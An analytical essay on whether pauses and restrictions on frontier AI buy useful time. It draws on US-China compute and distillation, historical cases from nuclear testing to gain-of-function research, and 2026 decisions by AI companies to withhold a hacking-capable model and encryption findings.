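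Chip production is similarly unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think the export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

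Yet Chinese models are only months behind. At the threefold rate, a developer with 7 percent of the leader's compute should be about 2.4 years behind, and one with 4 percent about 2.9 years behind, which is the range CNAS forecast. The seven-month lag that Epoch AI observes would be expected if the leader had only about twice as much compute.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which gives them access to much more computing power than China's own chips supply. ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026) cites the South China Morning Post as saying that remote access gives China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and could give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site and not far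 short of that of Colossus 2.

The US government also loosened the controls. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if US companies exported three million H200s in 2026, China would receive more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. So the first of CNAS's conditions failed, because the controls did not stay as strict or work as well as the forecast assumed.

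The comparison of data centres also exaggerates how far Chinese companies are behind in training, because US companies use much of their capacity to serve customers and no company trains a model on all of its chips at once. The gap in computing power for a single training run may therefore be smaller than 14 or 25 times.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the chip controls had never existed. According to the German broadcaster DW, China has gone from up to five years behind to just a few months. Even if that is right, Chinese companies with unlimited chips might have caught up or taken the lead. The controls have clearly held back China's computing power. On capability, the evidence shows at most that a leaky restriction on chips, with methods still spreading freely, left the followers well under two years behind.

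### Distillation

Distillation is another part of the explanation. A company sends a leading model many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader has already paid for the experiments that taught its model to answer well, and the follower gets the results by paying only for ordinary use. A ban on exporting chips doesn't stop this, because the follower doesn't need the leader's chips or parameters.

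On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

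People disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The published test results don't settle the matter, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. A plausible reason is that leading companies block their public models from writing attacks, so followers have no such answers to copy.

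If that is correct, withholding a dangerous ability from the public keeps it from the leader's own customers and also slows down the companies that would have copied it. The lag in dangerous abilities could then be longer than the lag in general ones, although the cyber results in the table don't show this consistently.

### If one country stopped

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that a halt has to include every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

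AI Futures Project gives a more favourable estimate in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It puts the US lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of both.

The two estimates differ mainly in the follower's assumed speed. If the follower is a time $L$ behind when the leader stops, and then progresses at a fraction $f$ of its earlier speed, it reaches the leader's stopping point after a time $L/f$. With a six-month lag, a catch-up time of one year means that $f = 1/2$, so Chinese progress would slow to half its present pace. The six-month estimate corresponds to no slowdown ($f = 1$).

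Catching up is also not the same as reaching the next danger. Suppose the leader would have reached some dangerous capability $D$ months after the date of the halt. If the leader never resumes, the follower gets there after $(L+D)/f$ months, and the halt has delayed the capability by

$$\frac{L+D}{f} - D.$$

If $f$ is 1, the delay is six months whatever $D$ is. If $f$ is one half and the danger was a year away, the delay is two years. The follower might slow further once it has nobody ahead to learn from, or speed up if its own AI systems start to do the research.

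The AI Futures Project does not assume that the leader would wait that long. It expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, so it estimates that acting alone would gain about a year at most. In the earlier example, where non-technical protection lowers a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year, a six-month delay lowers the risk to 48.7 percent and a year's delay to 47.5 percent. An unenforced agreement between the two countries would gain roughly two years, which lowers the risk to about 45 percent. These reductions are small, and they depend on the danger being the same whichever country's developer gets there first.

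A halt at the frontier also has a drawback for defenders. While the leaders are advancing, defenders can use models that are months ahead of anything an attacker can download. If the leaders stop and the followers don't, that advantage disappears within about a year, and everyone has access to models as capable as the leaders' last ones. A halt avoids this problem if it starts before a dangerous capability exists. After that point, it gives defenders time to repair known weaknesses, but they gradually lose their advantage in tools.

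Theft could make the leader's advantage smaller than the gap in test scores. The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so if a company races to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost at once. If companies instead slowed down and improved their security first, the United States could have a larger lead at the level of capability where it matters most.

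The same group expects an agreement that includes other countries to gain years, potentially decades. Twenty years of the same slow improvement in protection would lower the risk in the example from 50 percent to about 18 percent.

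## Case histories: what followed when earlier technologies were restricted

No international agreement has held back frontier AI, so estimates of how long one would last have to be based on other fields. Scientists and governments have restricted dangerous work before, usually without knowing how to make it safe. Three nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, and biologists put off some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. The US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and again in 2025. Since the Second World War, governments have also tried to stop the means of making nuclear weapons from spreading.

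### The nuclear test moratorium

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats in Geneva worked on a permanent ban. The moratorium was informal, with no inspectors and no penalty for leaving. France, which wasn't bound by it, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The talks had produced no agreement by the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, whether to resume testing dominated the new administration's early discussions of arms control. Burr and Montford (2003) write that pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War ended the moratorium. In a Gallup poll of July 1961, cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Americans approved of testing by two to one.

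The Soviet Union's decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961 was enough to bring the United States and Britain back to testing too. It announced in August that it would test in the atmosphere, and carried out 31 tests over the next three months. They included the largest bomb in history, which the JFK Library puts at 58 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, puts at 50. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) includes statements in which the Soviet government admitted that fallout harms living things but put national defence first. The United States began testing underground two weeks after the Soviet announcement, and in the atmosphere in April 1962, after Kennedy had failed to negotiate a ban. Britain went along with great reluctance. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear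 Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from its military or its atomic scientists.

Considered on its own, the moratorium clearly looks like a restriction that only postponed the danger. Nobody can prepare 31 nuclear tests in a few days, so Soviet engineers had presumably been getting ready while the moratorium still stood. The resulting overhang of bomb designs gave a head start to the side that had prepared. The atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962 released more energy than all other atmospheric tests combined. Some of them would have happened earlier without the moratorium, so it may not have increased the total, but it is hard to argue that it reduced it.

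Two years later, however, the same three governments signed a treaty that lasted. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to fallout from the new tests, which worried the public enough to force negotiations. Fallout probably wasn't the only cause, since the Cuban missile crisis had happened in October 1962 and diplomats had already been negotiating for years. The treaty of August 5, 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and another 113 countries later joined it. France and China did not, and they kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

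The danger from fallout declined after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Radioactive carbon in the atmosphere peaked in the mid-1960s and has fallen since. The treaty did not reduce the danger of nuclear war in the same way, because it allowed underground tests, which make up about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

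The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty might not have been possible without underground testing. This technical fix kept most of the radioactivity out of the air, and armed forces could accept the ban because they still had a way to test. But governments had been able to test underground for years before 1963, and they kept choosing to test in the atmosphere until the treaty banned it. AI treaties could similarly stop a visible harm while the larger danger keeps growing, because governments most easily accept restrictions that leave their main military and commercial aims alone.

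A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, written in 2011 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Soviet resumption of testing, credits the treaty with helping to stop testing, although it had still not entered into force. Between 1996 and 2011, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested. Most governments were complying with a rule that did not yet legally bind them, under conditions similar to those of the moratorium that collapsed in 1961. But the Cold War had ended, and the established nuclear powers had far less reason to test.

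### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

By the early 1970s biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some of them worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, because laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

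In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes they lacked. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

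About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. The conference came seven months after the letter, and the guidelines just under two years after it.

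The precautions were partly technical. For risky experiments, researchers had to use sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside. Nobody had such a strain ready when the conference met, and developing one took more than a year. The guidelines then specified which experiments needed it, and committees at each institution checked the work. Without the rules, a researcher in a hurry would have had little reason to use the weakened bacteria, which were harder to grow.

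The pause's effect on safety is less clear. NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments and experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. If the danger was always tiny, the work would probably have gone just as well without a pause. But the pause clearly produced information. In 1974 nobody knew whether the chance of disaster was one in ten or one in a billion, and a delay of months was a small sacrifice to avoid gambling on the answer. A pause on AI could likewise help people learn whether a danger is smaller or larger than they feared, even if nobody finds a way to remove it.

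The rules have also lasted far longer than the seven-month pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years with a policy that covers all biohazards and places fewer requirements on low-risk research. The proposal would also give local biosafety committees a stronger role. This history is some evidence against the view that the danger returns in full when a restriction ends, because the pause left behind a system of oversight that still operates.

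### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses or other infectious agents so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Researchers hope to learn how dangerous strains might evolve and how to prepare for them. In 2011 two teams made a type of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and people have argued since about whether such work is worth the risk of an escape.

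On October 17, 2014, the US government announced that it would stop funding some gain-of-function experiments. The pause cut off money for 21 studies, according to Discover. It lasted 38 months, ending on December 19, 2017, with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). By then the Department of Health and Human Services had a framework, known as P3CO, for reviewing proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses, but nobody had discovered a way to make the experiments safe. Experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the framework, though some said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

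ASPR's *Research Reviews*, from the department's office for emergency preparedness, lists only four projects that the review group examined while the framework was active. That might mean that researchers stopped proposing dangerous experiments, or that the definition missed most of them. Researchers on two of the four projects had received their grants in 2013, before the pause, and had to spend the money on other research while it lasted. The department approved both projects after the pause ended, so the pause mostly delayed them, apart from the extra conditions attached to approval.

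A dispute over another project shows how much depends on the definition. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics think the 2014 pause should have applied to it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), NIH told a House committee that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the later framework. Whether the pause covered the project does not depend on where COVID-19 came from. If experts cannot agree after years of investigation whether a restriction covered a project, researchers applying the same words in advance have considerable discretion. A limit on training compute is easier to interpret, although it measures the danger less directly.

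The next attempt, a broader policy from 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also sent back for revision the requirements on where federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

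The replacement, the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (2026), came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include viruses that spread more easily or resist treatment, and the revival of extinct ones. Researchers whose work begins to meet these criteria must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous each year, which leaves at least three-quarters unaudited.

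The policy does not stop the same experiments if someone other than the US government funds them. The government acknowledges that stopping those would take further legal action, and has asked a working group to look into it. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves certain foreign institutions or people. So the restriction applies most strictly to scientists who depend on US public money, who were already more closely supervised than most. Similarly, a voluntary pause in AI training restrains a company that was already worried enough to pause.

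Nobody has measured how the ban changed the danger, and the two sides disagree about whether it rose or fell. When the president signed the order, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics". If he is right, cancelling an experiment removes a chance of an accident and sacrifices almost nothing. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*), and one of its officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training. In the terms of the formal models, the two sides disagree about whether protection improves by itself during a restriction or comes from the research that the restriction stops.

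A broad ban can also stop research that few people fear. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* ("New US rules on high-risk pathogen research stir controversy among scientists", 2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remain suspended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of tighter rules share his worry about the vague wording.

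### Centrifuges and the spread of nuclear weapons

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons come closest to testing the claim that restrictions only buy time, because enriching uranium, a crucial step in making a bomb, became far cheaper while the restrictions were in place. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion, and a bomb needs a much higher share. Enrichment raises that share, and in 1945 it was a huge undertaking. The American plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit.

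A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. These comparisons come from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, whom Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

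Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. Kemp draws on the history of about 20 national centrifuge programmes and on once-secret studies by the US and British governments. Thirteen of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, in which Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, discusses Kemp's article. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry caught up with the machines, which had stayed much the same.

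Few countries built nuclear weapons, even though the cost of building them fell, many more states could afford it, controls on technology lost much of their force, and nobody found a way to make the weapons harmless. These conditions are close to the premises of the argument that delay is futile. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when South Africa also gave up its weapons. On average, a new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period, every eight in the second, and once in 24 years in the third.

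Few states have acquired weapons, so luck could explain some of the decline. At a constant average rate of ten states in 70 years, there would be about a 14 percent chance of seeing no more than one newcomer in the last 24 years. But the number of states able to build weapons grew throughout that time, so the rate should have risen if acquiring them had depended only on ability.

Kemp's explanation is that most states do not want nuclear weapons badly enough. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. A country with no serious enemy gains little from a bomb and could lose valuable economic and security ties by building one. Most states have also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and many see keeping that promise as part of being a responsible country. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to change states'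 motives, by reducing the threats that make states want a bomb and by shunning leaders who seek one. Chemical weapons offer a precedent, since the few dictators who built them were shunned.

Jenkins thinks the treaty has done better than early sceptics expected. Only nine of its members are known or suspected to have worked on nuclear weapons in secret, and all but Iraq and Syria either chose to stop or were persuaded to, well before they had a bomb. This count cannot include North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. North Korea was so isolated that its ties to the rest of the world gave it little reason to hold back, and Kemp counts it among the difficult cases.

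Other researchers give the obstacles more weight. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that plans and parts don't include tacit knowledge, the practical skill engineers gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. In the best-known case of nuclear smuggling, which supports this point, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe this spread as a challenge to older ideas about proliferation.

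Montgomery thinks the smuggled technology slowed its buyers down. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine of its own to pursue that design and needed six years, whereas countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. The buyers all needed the same unusual parts, which let American and British intelligence follow the trade and, in 2003, intercept a ship carrying parts to Libya. Even North Korea, which did learn to make centrifuges, used plutonium in its first nuclear test.

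This is good evidence that a stolen blueprint is less useful than it seems. It is a weaker answer to Kemp, because the same figures show that a competent state working alone could have a simple centrifuge in about two years. Montgomery also lists weak motives among the reasons programmes in Japan, Sweden, Australia and elsewhere never got far, so the two disagree mainly about how much the obstacles contributed. Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and that they hindered Libya and Iraq, whose governments were bad at running research.

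How much tacit knowledge matters for AI depends on whether people are trying to train a model or use a finished one. A company training a frontier model from scratch needs people with know-how that published papers don't fully convey. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs hardly any of that skill, because the model already works. The equivalent for nuclear smugglers would have been delivering complete, running centrifuge plants.

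Gheorghe attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to how the market for nuclear technology works. When many suppliers compete, buyers can get sensitive equipment on easy terms. The United States and the Soviet Union did little to limit such sales when their rivalry was at its worst, but they cooperated better from the mid-1970s, and after 1991 the United States could do much of the enforcement alone. On this theory, the restriction held because powerful states enforced it, and proliferation should pick up again as power spreads among more countries. An AI agreement that relied on the United States and China to restrain everyone else would similarly depend on relations between the two.

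Miller (2014) finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that US sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting one. These successes are easy to miss because a government that gives up the idea in advance has no programme to count. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller adds that civilian nuclear power attracts monitoring and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, so states that have it are no more likely to seek weapons than states that don't. Critics in a scholarly ISSF roundtable reply that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's role and the agreements among suppliers that began at about the same time.

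Their objection points to a problem for all of these explanations. The treaty took effect in 1970, suppliers began to coordinate in the mid-1970s, and sanctions became credible a few years later. These changes came so close together, and there are so few new nuclear states to explain, that no one can cleanly separate their effects. But all the explanations involve rules, incentives and skill rather than a technical fix to the weapon. Technology did help with detection, since a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, and with sabotage, as when the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iranian machines, but both slow a programme down without making the weapon any safer.

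Restrictions on nuclear weapons have not removed the danger, because existing arsenals could still destroy much of the world. They probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, and so reduced the ways a nuclear war could begin. This partial success would be a poor guide to AI if one misaligned system were enough to cause a global catastrophe.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four cases are very few. Even if all four restrictions had clearly lowered the danger, that would be unsurprising if restrictions in general worked only half the time, since one in 16 sets of four would turn out that way. By the usual 5 percent standard, the result would rule out only success rates below about 47 percent.

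Even that calculation is valid only if the cases are a random sample, and they aren't. Asilomar became famous partly because it went smoothly. Miller's point about sanctions applies more widely, because technologies that people quietly decided not to develop rarely become case studies. The historical record may also make nuclear restraint look safer than it was, because few people would be around to study the non-proliferation treaty if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a full-scale war. The verdict on a case can also depend on when the account ends. The test moratorium is a failure if the account ends in 1961, but looks more like a rough early version of the test ban treaty if it continues to 1963.

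AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that affect how well a restriction would hold.

| Restricted activity | How easily outsiders could see a breach | Who had to hold back | Commercial value at the time | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Easily, from fallout | Three states at first | None | Years |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly through publications | A small research community | Hardly any yet | Years |
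| Gain-of-function research | Mostly through grants and publications | Laboratories with US public money | Low | Years |
| Uranium enrichment for weapons | With difficulty, if the plant is small | Nearly all states | Some, as reactor fuel | Decades |
| Training frontier AI | Easily for huge data centres, poorly for research on algorithms | A few companies now, more later | Very high | Months |

One difference makes AI easier to restrict. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which gives inspectors much more to look for than a biologist's freezer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this, and would ban clusters stronger than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At a third of full speed, a cluster of that size would need about six years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. But 16 such chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025, a fortieth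 of Kemp's price for a small centrifuge plant, so inspectors would be searching for something much cheaper and more common. Scher and colleagues write that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception.

The bigger problem is that AI may advance faster than institutions can respond. It took nearly two years to get from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines, and almost five from the start of the test moratorium to the treaty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing power needed for a dangerous capability would fall to about a ninth over the first interval and about a two-hundredth over the second. A restriction on AI therefore has to slow the technology itself to give institutions a comparable chance. Berg's letter shows that a stopgap can at least begin at once, provided the people doing the work agree to it.

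Molecular biologists agreed to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, when hardly any money was at stake. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started in 1976, and its human insulin reached the market in 1982. AI companies already sell the technology that would be held back, so a restriction would immediately hurt their customers and investors. AI developers are therefore less likely to hold back for the reason Italy and Sweden did, which was that they had little to gain.

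Motives could favour restraint more with AI than they did with nuclear weapons. A working bomb serves the state that owns it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else. A government that was certain of the danger would therefore have no reason to build one in secret and strong reason to stop its rivals from building one. But many governments and companies are not certain, and an optimistic developer expects to get an obedient system and a great deal of money. Evidence that convinced such developers of the danger could help restrain AI, as norms and security guarantees helped restrain nuclear weapons, even if it brought nobody closer to a method of alignment.

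## Company pauses and withheld models in 2026: what was done with the time

In 2026 the leading AI companies held back some of their own work before anyone had a reliable way to align AI. Anthropic withheld from the public a model that was unusually good at attacking software. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new weaknesses in encryption, and both postponed training during the year. These decisions bound nobody else and could gain only limited time, so their value depended mostly on how people used that time.

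### Preparing for a capability to spread

The term adaptation buffer comes from Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. Her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues for accepting that dangerous AI capabilities will spread and preparing for them in the time between their first demonstration and their wide availability. It responds to a common argument in AI safety that governments have to stop dangerous models from spreading, because AI will make it much easier to cripple infrastructure or release new diseases and the world contains enough people who would do so. Toner considers stopping the spread unrealistic and fears that it would take authoritarian methods.

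Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They observe that most plans for managing AI risk try to change which systems developers build and who gets them. Such plans become harder to carry out as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with bad ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, whether by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. For example, a bank can defend against voice-cloning fraud by calling customers back before it sends a large payment, and it can refund those who still lose money. They apply the idea to loss of control to AI decision-makers as well as to misuse by people.

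In the formal models, adaptation makes an attempt less dangerous over the course of a ban. A buffer only provides time for adaptation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone is using that time well. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests first defining what society should be able to withstand, then identifying the capacities that would help, and then choosing what to measure. For the events of 2026, most of the available figures are counts that the companies chose to publish.

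### Mythos Preview: flaws found and flaws fixed

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had comparable models. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

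The partners, who soon numbered about 50, quickly found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. According to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model reported 23,019 flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Security firms checked 1,752 of the reports and confirmed nearly 1,600 (90.6 percent). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release.

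Most other repairs took longer. Anthropic acknowledged in a technical paper on the model that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, according to the website Mostly Serious. After the May update, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet, called the data "fishy" and criticized the company for withholding details. Some backlog is normal, because people who find a flaw usually give maintainers about 90 days to fix it before publishing it. But Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

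Even if the security firms did all their checking in the 45 days between the launch and the update, they handled only about 39 reports a day. At that pace, checking the backlog of 21,267 reports would take them another year and a half, not counting the time needed to write fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company shifted its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

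That last step matters because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build its attacks on Firefox. More frequent patches can therefore increase the danger to people who install them late.

### How soon other models caught up

UK AISI's tests give a rough idea of how long Mythos Preview was ahead. In April it became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar improvement the same month, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival was probably only weeks. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also completed a whole simulated attack, but in only one of ten attempts.

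In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The builders had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and the models did original security research to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models had some help, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

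Glasswing's partners had a few months before less careful developers could offer something similar, and eight months before a much stronger kind of attacker existed. The backlog of open-source reports would take longer than that to clear. Companies such as Mozilla benefited from the early access because they could check a report, write the fix and send it to users themselves. Volunteers who maintain small programs in the evenings got a list of urgent problems but no extra time to fix them.

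Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models in April. The institute's result doesn't refute this, because the institute tested how well the model could carry out a complete attack, which is a different skill from finding flaws in code. Restricting the model could have delayed complete attacks while doing little to keep individual flaws secret.

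### Encryption whose replacement already existed

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed.

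They told the US government first and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They have not named any affected algorithm and are withholding their methods. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards against using their other models to develop such attacks.

A defence already existed when the weaknesses were discovered. NIST, the US standards agency, had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. It commissioned them because a large quantum computer could break much of today's cryptography, and they rest on different mathematics that does not share the new weaknesses. Glasswing's partners needed thousands of separate repairs, but most users of the affected cryptography need one replacement, which specialists have already designed and examined. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch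 their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

No one is responsible for managing the transition for everyone. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, advised an immediate transition on December 2, but banks, hospitals and door-lock makers each have to arrange their own. They also received inconsistent guidance about the urgency. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its notice, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

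The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Two companies found them independently within what they call "recent months", which suggests that a third with an equally strong model could too. The announcement also makes searching more attractive, because others now know there is something to find. If a Chinese developer is four to eight months behind, as most comparisons of released models suggest, it could be able to find them between April and August 2027. The date would be earlier if the first discovery came well before the announcement (the companies are keeping the discovery date secret), and later if unreleased models have a longer lead than released ones. By this rough estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish their own switch at about the right time, but an organisation that takes three years would finish too late.

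Switching to new standards cannot protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied. If the weaknesses affect their encryption, a spy who stored the messages can read them once the method is known. Withholding the method delays this, which helps because some secrets lose their value with age.

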